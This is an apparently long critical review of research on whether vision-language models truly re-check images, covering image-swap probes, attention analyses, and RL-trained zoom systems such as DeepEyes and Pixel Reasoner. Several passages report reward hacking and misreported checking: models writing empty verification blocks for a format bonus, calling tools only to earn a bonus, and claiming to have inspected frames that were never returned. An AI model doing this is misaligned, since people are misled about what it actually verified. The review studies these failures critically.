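This suggests that the training made VL-Rethinker better at solving problems without making it better at checking its work against the image. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakened an existing ability to look. The comparison is also fairly noisy, because these models get about half the questions wrong even without a swap, and a wrong answer for image A can happen to be right for image B. Shi and colleagues also didn't test a version trained with GRPO alone, so the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning can't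 be separated.

### Is the test unfair?

After replacing image A with image B, the program runs the whole text through the model again with image B in A's place. Nothing of image A remains except what the model wrote about it, so the input is the same as if the model had seen image B all along and misdescribed it. Checking an image is meant to catch such misdescriptions. This weakens the possible objection that models have no reason to watch for a swap because images don't normally change in the middle of an answer.

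A fair objection is that such misdescriptions are unusual. A model's earlier text about an image is mostly right, so relying on it is normally sensible. Here, the text is detailed and consistent but based on the wrong picture, and a model might catch an isolated slip of its own more often than this. The drop shows that the reflective phrase doesn't reliably make a model check the image, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes go uncorrected.

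Shi and colleagues also tested whether the appended phrase caused the poor results. Thinking models write their own reflective phrases in 93% to 97% of responses, so the researchers swapped the image at those points instead, using the standard method only for responses without such phrases. The Thinking models' accuracy hardly changed, going from 36.6% to 35.2% at 8 billion parameters and from 34.1% to 35.3% at 235 billion. The accuracy of the Instruct models, which reflected because of a system prompt, fell from 46.6% to 34.9% and from 61.3% to 53.1%.

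They then tried ten phrasings of the reflective statement. Average probe accuracy was 38.9% for the smaller Thinking model and 36.5% for the larger one. The paper's text gives the standard deviation across phrasings as at most 1.1 points, but its table gives 3.1 to 4.9 points for the four models tested. The table's figures mean that wording affects accuracy more than the text suggests, but the spread is still far too small to close the gap.

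In a human study, five volunteers each examined 50 pairs of images and found the relevant difference every time, so the edits were visible. But their task was easier than the model's, because they were asked to compare two images, while the model had one image and a misleading description of another.

The most convincing check replaced the original images with unrelated ones, which left the questions without sensible answers. Another language model then judged whether each response showed that the model being tested had noticed a problem. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking noticed in only 35.6% of cases, and its Instruct variant in 70.4%. Because the images were unrelated, the models can't have failed because the differences were too subtle.

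### A user's request works much better

The same models usually do look again when a user asks them to. In this version of the test, the experimenters end the model's first response and add a new message from the user: "Check the image again and re-examine." The model has image B and the same earlier reasoning as before. They also tried two variations to find out why a request works. One replaced the reflective phrase with an alarm inside the model's own response: "[VERIFICATION REQUIRED] Image hash mismatch. Manual re-inspection mandated." The other added the markers of a new user message but left the message empty. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

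| Model | Base | Reflective phrase | Alarm text | Empty user message | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 85.4 |

The largest Thinking model recovered to 85.4%, nearly its base accuracy, so it can still read image B after a long and misleading chain of thought. The alarm helped the Thinking models somewhat, and the empty message made little difference, so recovery seems to require both a new message and a meaningful request.

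Shi and colleagues see this as a failure of control rather than ability. Part of the reason a request to re-examine works so much better may also be that it starts a new response, in which the model can solve the problem afresh. When the model continues its old response, it has already stated an answer and has little left to do but confirm it. The request may also act as a hint that the answer was wrong. Even if both explanations are right, the reflective phrase is still not evidence that the model checked.

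The results cover only open models, because the interfaces to closed ones don't let outsiders insert text into a response. Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash Preview only by sending a user's request along with image B. It scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% from scratch.

They also varied how much of the original reasoning they kept. On the MathVerse questions, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 96.5% correctly with none of it, 58.5% with the first quarter, 39.0% with half, 27.0% with three quarters and 22.5% with all of it. Accuracy fell most when the first quarter was added, which would make sense if the model describes the image early in its reasoning and then relies on that description. Length alone can't explain the drop, since a user's request restores accuracy even with all of the reasoning kept.

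### Attention to image tokens

To explain the failure, Shi and colleagues measured attention. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens that came before. They added up the weight on image tokens and averaged it over the heads in a layer to score how strongly the model draws on the image as it generates that token.

Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, had already shown that such scores decline as a response grows. On questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, attention to image tokens fell to 20–30% of its initial level after about 300 tokens. Some decline is inevitable because the image and the added text share a fixed total of attention. But if all tokens got equal weight, 300 tokens of reasoning after a 1,000-token image would lower the image's share only to about 77%.

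A decline isn't necessarily a fault either. Once a model has written that an angle is 60°, it doesn't need the image to subtract 60 from 180. Jian and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which they call visual dependency. At a given point in the response, they remove the image tokens and compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without them:

visual dependency = √(Σ (√*p*<sub>i</sub> − √*q*<sub>i</sub>)²) ÷ √2

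*p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token *i* with the image, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is its probability without it. The result is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of likely tokens don't overlap. If a model gives "60" a probability of 90% and "50" a probability of 10% with the image, but 50% each without it, the visual dependency is about 0.32. Visual dependency is closer to the working test than attention is, because it measures the image's effect on what the model writes. It also fell as responses grew longer.

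Both measures were lower for OpenVLThinker than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its starting model. Jian and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning increased OpenVLThinker's reliance on text. But the cold-start examples that such models imitate before reinforcement learning may also be a cause. Jian and colleagues note that developers often create these examples by having a text-only model reason about a written description of the image, which could teach the new model to neglect the image itself.

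In VisualSwap, Shi and colleagues averaged attention over the 100 tokens before and after the reflective phrase in 100 cases. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the score, presumably a percentage, rose from 2.54 to 4.98 after the model's own reflective phrase and from 1.80 to 6.49 after a user's request. In one layer of the 235-billion-parameter Thinking model, the corresponding increases were from 1.35 to 2.41 and from 0.65 to 2.85.

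These numbers don't quite support the paper's summary that models say they are looking without doing so. Attention to the image nearly doubled after the reflective phrase. In the larger model, it was not much lower than after a user's request, and in another layer the two were equal at about 1.2. But accuracy was 34.1% after the reflective phrase and 85.4% after the user's request, so the amount of attention can't explain the whole difference.

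There is better evidence that attention contributes. Shi and colleagues doubled the weights on image tokens in every layer while the model wrote its continuation. Probe accuracy rose by 18.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from 36.6% to 54.8%, and by 7.9 points for the Instruct variant. The Thinking model's gain recovered a little under half of its drop. Because the experiment changes attention directly, it shows that more attention to the image can improve answers after a swap. Shi and colleagues don't report the effect when the image hasn't been swapped, so the change may hurt performance in ordinary use.

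A high attention score doesn't guarantee that the model uses what it attends to. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that models often attend to the right part of an image while giving a wrong answer. An attention plot can show that a model gave the evidence some weight, but to show that the answer depended on it, researchers have to change the image or the attention and see whether the answer changes.

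### Training models to look back

Several groups have tried to train models to return to the image. They support their methods with attention plots and benchmark scores rather than tests that swap the image. The benchmark scores are informative only when compared with those of a model trained the same way but without the part meant to make it look again.

Jian and colleagues directly rewarded attention to the image when training their model, Reflection-V. They first built cold-start examples in which a text-only model has to keep asking a multimodal model for details of the picture, and discarded examples that the text-only model solved after one request. During GRPO, a correct answer then earned an extra reward equal to half the ratio of the model's attention to the image in the second half of the response to that in the first half. The extra reward was therefore 0.15 if attention in the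 second half was 30% of that in the first, and 0.40 if it was 80%.

Reflection-V's attention to the image declined more slowly than OpenVLThinker's, but Reflection-V was rewarded for this. A model could also raise the ratio by attending less to the image at the beginning. The slower decline in visual dependency is more persuasive, because no reward depended on it. The attention reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five benchmarks by only about 1.2 points. The cold start mattered more, since leaving it out lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When Jian and colleagues replaced it with the usual reasoning from written descriptions, the model did no better than with no cold start. Examples whose reasoning repeatedly returns to the image therefore seem useful, whether or not they teach the model to check itself.

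*Look-Back* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a format, a specially marked block in which the model is supposed to verify its reasoning against the image. A response with the block gets only 0.033 more reward than one with an ordinary chain of thought, compared with 1 for a correct answer. But if all 12 rollouts on a question are correct and half contain the block, their rewards differ only by this bonus, and GRPO gives the rollouts with the block an advantage of +1 and those without it an advantage of −1.

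The reward doesn't depend on what the block contains. When training started from an older model, Qwen2-VL, the model learned to write empty blocks, which still earned the reward. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the blocks had content, and plots of individual examples show attention to the image rising sharply inside them. Selected examples can't show how often attention rises or whether the rise changes the model's answers.

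The accuracy gains were modest. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the starting model scored 61.8% and plain GRPO raised this to 65.7%. The two versions of Look-Back reached 67.6% and 67.3%, but they also had a cold start that the plain GRPO model lacked. Without the cold start, both scored 66.7%, so the format reward alone added about one point.

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, tried to prevent empty reflection. Their method, Visual Re-Examination (VRE), has the model generate its own examples of reflection, then rewards reflections judged to add new visual information. The judge is Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model that cannot see the image. It assesses from the wording whether the reflection seems to re-inspect the image and find something relevant, so an invented detail could be rewarded as much as a real one.

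One of Lv and colleagues' examples shows how a reflection can look useful without correcting the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model worked out a circle's diameter incorrectly, wrote that it had re-examined the picture, and then calculated the diameter as 10. It immediately gave the actual length as 10√2, which was the right option but contradicted its own calculation. After a further round of supervised training, the model's reflection identified the contradiction. Lv and colleagues also report that VRE's reflections are harder to predict from the preceding text than Look-Back's, which they take as further evidence that reflections contain new information, although fabricated details are also hard to predict.

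They also publish attention maps. In one, the model first misses a dustpan, then focuses on it during the reflection. Accuracy on V* rose from 76.4% to 84.3% without zooming. This is a substantial gain, but the training included about 20,000 questions from Wu and Xie's V* dataset, and they did not compare the model with one trained by plain reinforcement learning on the same questions. The gain could come from practice at finding small objects, with the reflections adding little.

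MIRROR, the system in *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, gives the model a marked picture to look at between attempts. The model names what to check, and a separate model, Molmo-7B, finds and marks it. MIRROR is trained entirely by supervised learning, on about 24,000 examples, so its results are evidence about the value of looking again rather than about reinforcement learning.

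MIRROR also has the best comparison model, which is the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same material rewritten as plain questions and answers. This plain training raised V* accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, while MIRROR reached 83.8%. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, plain training reached 75.2% and MIRROR 86.8%. The marking tool helped little without MIRROR's training. On MM-Vet, a general benchmark, giving the tool to the untrained model raised its score only from 56.6 to 57.9, while MIRROR scored 66.7.

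The published attention maps add little to this, because they show selected examples from before any mark appears. The accuracy results are much stronger evidence that the whole procedure works, but they don't show how much the answering model checks for itself. Molmo-7B supplies information by pointing to the relevant object, and a correctly placed mark can help even a model that would not have found the object by looking again. Putting some marks in the wrong place would show how much the final answer depends on what the model sees at the marked spot.

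## DeepEyes: search, comparison and confirmation learned from rewards

DeepEyes can zoom in on parts of an image, which gives it new pixels that it couldn't get by looking back at the same image tokens. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, released it in May 2025, revised the paper in March 2026 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR. They showed the model no examples of how to search, and report that it learned to search a picture, compare regions and confirm doubtful details from rewards alone. There is good evidence that it learned to zoom, but much weaker evidence that zooming made it accurate.

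### Training without examples

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO for 80 iterations. Each iteration used 256 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the full run produced about 328,000 rollouts. A rollout could contain up to six tool calls.

Although the model had no cold start, it did not have to discover zooming by itself, because the system prompt describes the zoom tool and includes an example call. The prompt for each question also includes an instruction to call the tool "if needed". The starting model could already draw boxes around objects. It scored 89.1% on RefCOCO, which tests this skill, and training raised that only to 89.8%. Gains on three similar benchmarks were between 0.3 and 1.0 points. In later tests, *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured gains of up to about five points on some parts of these benchmarks and slight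 losses on others. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught the model to use this existing skill when calling the zoom tool.

Even so, the model rarely zoomed in at first, and its early crops often missed the relevant area. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this partly through their choice of training questions. The training set contains about 22,000 questions on photographs from Wu and Xie's V* training data, 14,000 on scientific charts and diagrams, and 11,000 general reasoning problems. In the released dataset, they make the zoom tool available only for the photographs and charts.

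DeepEyes also filtered the photograph questions to favour those that the starting model could answer only with the right crop. Training on the filtered questions instead of the unfiltered ones raised the score on V* from 86.9% to 91.6% and on HR-Bench 8K from 67.3% to 71.0%.

But the filter reflects what the model could do before training, and a question that needed a crop then may not need one later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model without the tool as training progressed. Its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. If the same happened on the training questions, many of the questions chosen because they required zooming stopped requiring it well before training ended.

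### A bonus for calling, if the answer is right

The other remedy was the tool bonus. The reward for a rollout is:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward + tool bonus

The bonus applies only if the final answer is correct and the rollout contains at least one tool call. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that uses this reward as a baseline, writes the bonus as binary and points out that it gives no guidance on how to use the tool. Once a rollout meets both conditions, the number and quality of its calls don't change the bonus.

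To illustrate the effect on training, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the bonus is 0.5, and four rollouts on the same question have the outcomes below. The format reward is the same for all four, so it cancels out.

| Rollout | Answer | Made a call? | Reward | Advantage with bonus | Advantage without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | yes | 1.5 | +1.35 | +1.00 |
| B | right | no | 1.0 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
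| C | wrong | yes | 0 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| D | wrong | no | 0 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.65. The bonus shifts credit from B to A, though both answers are right and A's crop may not have helped. Rollout C gets no bonus for its call, even if the crop framed the target perfectly and the model then misread it.

Now suppose that all four answers are right and two of the rollouts made calls. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, so the advantages are +1 for the rollouts with calls and −1 for those without. This difference comes entirely from the bonus, whether or not the model used the crop. The size of the bonus doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages even for a bonus of 0.01.

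The penalty on direct answers grows as they become rarer. If all 16 rollouts are right and 15 of them made a tool call, the one that answered directly gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones would get under a plain outcome reward. So on questions the model has mastered, this reward penalizes a correct direct answer as if it were a mistake, until every rollout contains a call.

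As this arithmetic suggests, the finished model almost always zooms. Ma and colleagues report that DeepEyes zooms on every question, and Zhao and colleagues put the figure above 94%.

### Three stages of training

Zheng and colleagues tracked which image regions the calls selected, using the questions that come with a box around the target. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap.

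IoU is only a rough guide to whether a crop is useful. If a target's box is 100 by 100 pixels, a 200 by 200 pixel crop that contains the whole target has an IoU of 10,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25. A 100 by 100 pixel crop placed 50 pixels too far to the left has a higher IoU, 5,000 ÷ 15,000 = 0.33, even though it contains only half of the target.

Zheng and colleagues divide the training run into three stages:

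1. Up to about step 20, the model makes more and more calls, but IoU stays low. Responses first get longer and then, from step 8, much shorter, as the model drops wordy descriptions of the image and announcements that it is going to use the tool.
2. From step 20 to step 45, it calls very often. IoU and accuracy both rise substantially.
3. From step 45 to step 80, it makes fewer calls and writes shorter responses, while IoU and accuracy stay high.

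The rise in IoU is evidence that the model learned to place its crops better, even though it got no reward for placing them well. This presumably happened because rollouts with good crops ended in correct answers more often, at least early in training. If crops had never affected the answers, it is hard to see why they would have moved towards the target.

The finished model calls the zoom tool almost every time, which contradicts Zheng and colleagues' interpretation of the last stage as a sign that the model zooms "only when necessary". A simpler explanation for the falling number of calls is that the model gets the bonus for only one call per rollout. Extra calls don't increase the bonus and create more chances for error, so the model could learn to make one reasonable call and stop, without learning to judge whether it needs that call.

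### Four patterns, one example each

The behaviours that made DeepEyes well known are four "thinking patterns", each of which Zheng and colleagues illustrate with a rollout.

In the DeepEyes example of visual search, the question is whether a wetsuit is wet. The model writes that it can't tell from the whole picture, and its first crop misses the wetsuit. It then crops the area around the wetsuit, mentions how the material clings to the body and the reflections on the wet sand, and concludes that the wetsuit appears to be wet.

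In the example of visual comparison, the model is asked which of four charts in a figure shows the least variable data. It enlarges each in turn, describes (a) as volatile and (b) as less so, and chooses (c). In the example of visual confirmation, it first expresses uncertainty about the shape of a window, then zooms in several times and answers confidently. In the example of the last pattern, hallucination mitigation, it first mixes up the colours of a person's trousers and blazer, then enlarges the region and corrects itself.

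These rollouts are sensible, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the patterns occur or whether the starting model produces them with the same tool and prompt. Four selected examples can't establish that the patterns are typical or that the training created them. In the chart example, the question calls for a comparison. A rollout that looked only at chart (c) and guessed correctly would have earned the same reward as the one that inspected all four.

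Useful sequences of several crops may be uncommon in a model like this. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) found that one well-placed zoom was very competitive. Extending its method to several calls gave poor results, probably because several meaningful zooms are too hard for Qwen2.5-VL to learn without supervised examples. That experiment used a different reward, so it is only indirect evidence about DeepEyes, though the successor model, DeepEyesV2, did add a cold start.

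The labels "confirmation" and "hallucination mitigation" imply that the crop settles a doubt or fixes an error, which is a stronger claim than the other two labels make. POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, offers a check on this. Zheng and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.7%, but that it fell from 85.9% to 84.0% on the adversarial questions, which are about absent objects that one would expect in such a scene. Ma and colleagues found a larger fall on those questions, from 85.9% to 81.4%, and a small fall overall. If zooming helped the model detect that an object is absent, accuracy on these questions should have risen. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DeepEyes nearly always reported its target as visible even in crops that didn't contain it.

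The failed rollouts may be the most interesting. In one, the model first describes an awning as green. Its second crop misses the awning and shows something blue, and the model changes its answer to a wrong one. The search was poor, but the answer does seem to have depended on the crop. In another, the model finds the right chart and enlarges it but misreads the trend, so having the right crop didn't help.

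Ma and colleagues describe a case where DeepEyes fails at comparison. The model is asked how a person and a car are positioned relative to each other, which the whole picture shows well enough. It enlarges only the car, loses the spatial relation between them and answers wrongly. The researchers argue that the model would do better not to zoom on questions like this.

### Is this how people search?

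Zheng and colleagues write in their abstract that the patterns "closely mirror human visual reasoning processes". The comparison is based on resemblance, since people also search, compare and double-check. Psychologists study visual search more strictly, by varying the number of irrelevant objects, called distractors, and measuring how much harder the target becomes to find.

A red square among blue squares "pops out", so people find it about equally fast whether there are five blue squares or fifty. In conjunctive search, only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares. Each added distractor then makes the search slower, because people have to inspect the items individually.

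Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, ran such experiments on multimodal models and 90 people. Models don't have meaningful reaction times here, so the researchers compared accuracy. To make the task hard enough for people, they showed them each picture only briefly, for instance for 1.5 seconds. In the main version, the model or person had to say which quarter of the picture contained the target, so guessing would score 25%.

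In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a "2" among up to 99 "5"s, or the reverse. When the target also had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and the number of distractors had almost no effect on accuracy (correlation 0.02). When all the digits had the same colour, accuracy fell as distractors were added (correlation −0.27). It fell about as steeply when only the combination of shape and colour distinguished the target. People show the same contrast between the first condition and the other two.

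GPT-4o also resembled people when the target was a larger circle among smaller ones. Its accuracy was 83% for the largest targets, regardless of the number of distractors. For the smallest targets it was 43%, with a clear decline as distractors increased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed parts of this pattern. Llama 3.2 90B performed poorly throughout, though it too did best when the target had its own colour.

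A third experiment used shaded discs that look like spheres lit from one side, with the odd one out lit from the opposite side. People notice spheres lit from below especially well, perhaps because light normally comes from above. GPT-4o found 73% of the targets lit from below and 55% of those lit from above. It therefore resembled people in which spheres it found more easily, but this isn't a clear case of pop-out because the number of distractors didn't affect accuracy in any of the lighting conditions.

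None of this tests DeepEyes, and Burden and colleagues note that they tried only a few prompts. But these models had no zoom tool and answered from one view of the picture, and the best of them still showed a recognisably human pattern. So a human-like result does not by itself show that a model inspects things one after another, or that training it to zoom made it search as people do.

Burden and colleagues' method also suggests a way to test whether DeepEyes searches as people do. If it does, it should need about one call to find a target that pops out, however crowded the picture, and more calls as distractors increase in a conjunctive search. A model that has only learned to earn its bonus would make about one call in both cases. Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison, so their claim of human likeness rests on descriptions of a few rollouts.

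### What the bonus and the crops contributed

Zheng and colleagues trained several variants of the model to find out which parts of the method mattered. One had no tool bonus, one got the bonus for any call even if the answer was wrong, and one reasoned in text only and never had the tool. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
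| Text-only training | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Tool, bonus for any call | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepEyes (bonus only if correct) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model made fewer and fewer zoom calls and eventually stopped. With a bonus for any call, it kept zooming at a steady rate but didn't develop further. Only a bonus that depended on a correct answer led to more calls and longer responses as training progressed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this condition is necessary.

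The paper's other scores make the no-bonus result hard to interpret. The model trained without the bonus had stopped zooming, so it should have performed roughly like the text-only model, which had no crops either. Instead, it scored 22 points below the text-only model on HR-Bench 4K, and 15 points below the model before any training. Removing the bonus evidently had some other harmful effect as well, perhaps on how the model responds to a prompt that offers a tool, so its gap of nearly 22 points to DeepEyes doesn't measure how much zooming helps.

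Other groups have also had different results with the bonus. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models to zoom with an outcome reward alone, and they still got some benefit from calls. Adding 0.1 points for correct answers with a call changed how the models called the tool, especially Qwen2.5-VL, but not the main result, that training mostly made calls less harmful. *FaithEyes* (2026) reports that a bonus conditional on correct answers made calls fall towards zero and never recover. Its models call the tool by writing code, which can fail to run. On questions the model can't answer, a conditional bonus doesn't reward it for keeping that code working, whereas DeepEyes only has to supply four numbers. Whether models keep zooming after training seems to depend on such details at least as much as on whether zooming is useful.

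The text-only variant is the more important comparison because it was trained on the same data. On V* it scored 88.5%, an improvement of 17.3 points compared with 18.9 for DeepEyes, and the difference amounts to three questions out of 191. On HR-Bench 4K the text-only model scored very slightly higher than DeepEyes. So on these two benchmarks, training on the questions without zooming gives nearly all of the improvement.

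HR-Bench 8K is the exception, and it is the paper's best evidence for zooming. DeepEyes scored 72.6%, while the text-only model scored 60.8%, lower than its score before training. The text-only model's score fell only on questions about single objects. It answered 92.3% of those correctly in the 4K version and 69.3% in the 8K version, where the same objects come with more surroundings. DeepEyes fell only from 91.3% to 86.8%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the training data contained no images of that size, and that cropping let DeepEyes avoid the problem. This is plausible, and cropping should help most in this situation.

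But the gap shrank when Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison. They trained the same starting model in text only, on the same mixture of data and also for 80 iterations, and it scored 70.2% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 71.5% for DeepEyes in the same tests. The advantage of zooming thus fell from 11.8 points to 1.3, which is well within the sampling error for 200 questions. The two groups' text-only models differ by 9.4 points on HR-Bench 8K, but by only 3.2 on V* and 1.8 on HR-Bench 4K. A difference in training or in the handling of very large images probably explains this, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell which.

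Ma and colleagues also trained their own model, AutoTool, which first chooses whether to use the tool and can earn a bonus for a correct answer either way. For most of training, they adjusted the two bonuses so that the model chose the tool about half the time. AutoTool scored 90.1% on V* and 74.0% on HR-Bench 8K, against 87.4% and 71.5% for DeepEyes, and finished HR-Bench 8K in 33 minutes rather than 53. The differences in accuracy are small, but they suggest that a model can skip many of the calls DeepEyes makes without losing accuracy.

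### How large was the improvement?

The main result is a gain of 18.9 points on V*, from 71.2% to 90.1%. In the table below, every later score for DeepEyes is lower than 90.1%, and two of the three later scores for the starting model are higher than 71.2%. Shao and colleagues got 80.6% from the starting model when it answered directly. Zhao and colleagues list the starting model at 78.5%, a figure taken from another paper, and DeepEyes at 85.6%. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested DeepEyes in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* and got 83.3%.

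| Source | Starting model on V* | DeepEyes on V* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 71.2 | 90.1 | 18.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 69.1 | 87.4 | 18.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 78.5 | 85.6 | 7.1 |
| Shao and colleagues | 80.6 | not tested | |
| Wang and colleagues | not tested | 83.3 | |

Ma and colleagues' result shows that a gain of about 18 points isn't unique to the original paper. Their starting model scored even lower overall than Zheng and colleagues' did. It did worse on objects' attributes (67.0% against 73.9%) but better on their positions (72.4% against 67.1%), so neither group's test is simply stricter than the other's. Ma and colleagues had every model reason before answering, which may put an untrained model at a disadvantage. Prompts, limits on image size and the rules for recognising an answer can all change such scores by several points, and a model trained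 with a particular format has an advantage when the test uses it.

If the higher baselines are closer to what Qwen2.5-VL-7B can do, then part of the 18.9-point gain is DeepEyes learning to show abilities the starting model already had. Because the two groups used different test conditions, it would be unfair to subtract Shao and colleagues' 80.6% from Wang and colleagues' 83.3% and report a gain of only 2.7 points. It is also unfair to treat 18.9 as a property of the method. A gain of 7 to 19 points seems a reasonable summary, and the text-only results suggest that most of it doesn't require zooming.

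In Zheng and colleagues' own results, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model with no zoom training, reached 87.9% on V*, answering four fewer questions correctly than DeepEyes. ZoomEye, which searches the image by a fixed, hand-written procedure, reached 90.6%. On HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyes beat Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 2.2 points and ZoomEye by 3.3.

Wang and colleagues found that DeepEyes scored 83.3% with its tool and the same when they prompted the trained model without it. The model did about as well when its crops came from the wrong part of the picture.

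## Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3: search behaviour shown first, then reinforced

DeepEyes learned to zoom without any example rollouts, but it usually zooms only once per question. Pixel Reasoner (May 2025) and Mini-o3 (September 2025) start from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and are first trained on example rollouts (a cold start) that include bad crops, second attempts and remarks about checking. As a result, both models search more elaborately than DeepEyes, but it is harder to tell how much of this behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

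### Why a model avoids a tool it uses badly

In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model two operations, cropping an image and selecting up to 8 of a video's 16 frames. Before any training, the model tried an operation in 20.2% of rollouts. Of those, 40.6% hit an execution error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer and only 23.2% ended in a right one. When the model reasoned in text alone, it was right 49.5% of the time.

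Under GRPO, this gap discourages cropping. If these averages held on a single question, the mean reward would be about 0.44 and the standard deviation about 0.50. Rollouts with an operation would then have an average advantage of −0.42, and text-only rollouts +0.11. The model would crop less and so get less practice at cropping. Su and colleagues call this the "learning trap". Many of the training questions don't require a close look, so the model loses little reward when it stops cropping.

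In these experiments, without a cold start, the model went from using an operation in about 20% of rollouts to never using one. A cold start raised the rate to about 55%, but with a plain outcome reward the rate still fell to zero within 240 training steps.

### Examples with deliberate mistakes

Pixel Reasoner's cold start uses 7,500 example rollouts: 5,500 with operations and 2,000 with only text. Su and colleagues first had GPT-4o write whole rollouts, but it sometimes made a bad crop, ignored it and answered correctly anyway. Imitating such rollouts could teach a model to ignore its crops. They therefore assembled examples from a template, using images in which the relevant detail's location was already known. Each example has a description of the whole image, a crop of the known location, a description of that crop and the answer.

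In 70% of the image examples, they inserted one or two bad crops before the good one:

| Share of image examples | Inserted mistake |
|---|---|
| 30% | none |
| 20% | one random box that misses the target |
| 20% | two random boxes that miss the target |
| 30% | a box that contains the target but is much too large |

Only 10% of the video examples contain a mistake. A mask removes the bad calls from the loss, so the model learns what to do after a bad call without learning to imitate it.

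The corrections are artificial, especially after the random boxes. The next box is right because it is based on the annotated target location, which the failed crop does not reveal. These examples can teach a model to try again after a miss, but not how to work out where to look.

The examples of mistakes still helped. Without them, the model averaged 72.9 over four benchmarks, compared with 77.5 for the full model, 75.0 without the curiosity reward described below and 75.2 without any cold start. Only leaving out reinforcement learning lowered the average further, to about 70. The model trained without the examples of mistakes kept making calls, but more and more of them failed, and it answered from its text reasoning anyway. Su and colleagues also show a rollout in which a request for video frames returns only an error message, yet the model describes what "the cropped video frames show".

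### The curiosity reward

To get the model out of the learning trap, Su and colleagues pay it to keep trying:

reward = correctness + *α* × max(*H* − rate, 0) × *c* + *β* × min(*N* − *n*, 0)

Correctness is 1 or 0. The rate is the share of rollouts on the same question that use an operation, *c* is 1 if this rollout uses one and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of operations it uses. The settings are *α* = 0.5, *H* = 0.3, *β* = 0.05 and *N* = 1, with eight rollouts per question.

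If only one of the eight rollouts crops, that rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two do, each gets 0.025. With three or more, the rate is above 30% and there is no bonus. The last term subtracts 0.05 for every operation after the first.

Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this one doesn't require a right answer. It matters little when a group contains both right and wrong answers, since 0.0875 is small compared with 1. But if all eight rollouts are wrong and only one of them cropped, the standard GRPO formula gives that one an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. So the bonus can keep the model cropping while it is still bad at it, but sometimes rewards useless crops.

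The model's use of operations fell for about 50 training steps, stayed level for about 150 and then climbed to around 80% of rollouts. The bonus can't explain most of that climb, because it is zero for any question on which the model already uses operations more than 30% of the time. Presumably, rollouts with operations had begun to end in right answers more often, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that the accuracy gap between rollouts with and without operations narrowed. This is better evidence than DeepEyes offers that operations became useful during training. The finished model is also somewhat selective, using an operation on 78.5% of V* questions and 57.8% of questions in TallyQA-Complex, a counting benchmark.

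However, the penalty for extra operations discourages self-correction. If all eight rollouts are right, but four made one crop and the other four made a bad crop and then a good one, the rewards are 1 and 0.95, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A second crop raises the expected reward only on questions where it makes a right answer more likely. The penalty could therefore remove pointless corrections and keep useful ones, but Su and colleagues don't report how often the finished model corrects a crop or whether the answer improves when it does.

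### Is Pixel Reasoner's self-correction emergent?

Most of the image examples demonstrate self-correction, so it isn't emergent in the sense of never having been demonstrated. The model could probably already do it before training, since Su and colleagues describe the cold start as preserving an existing ability. The best argument for calling it emergent is that no reward term specifically rewards a correction, and one term slightly discourages it.

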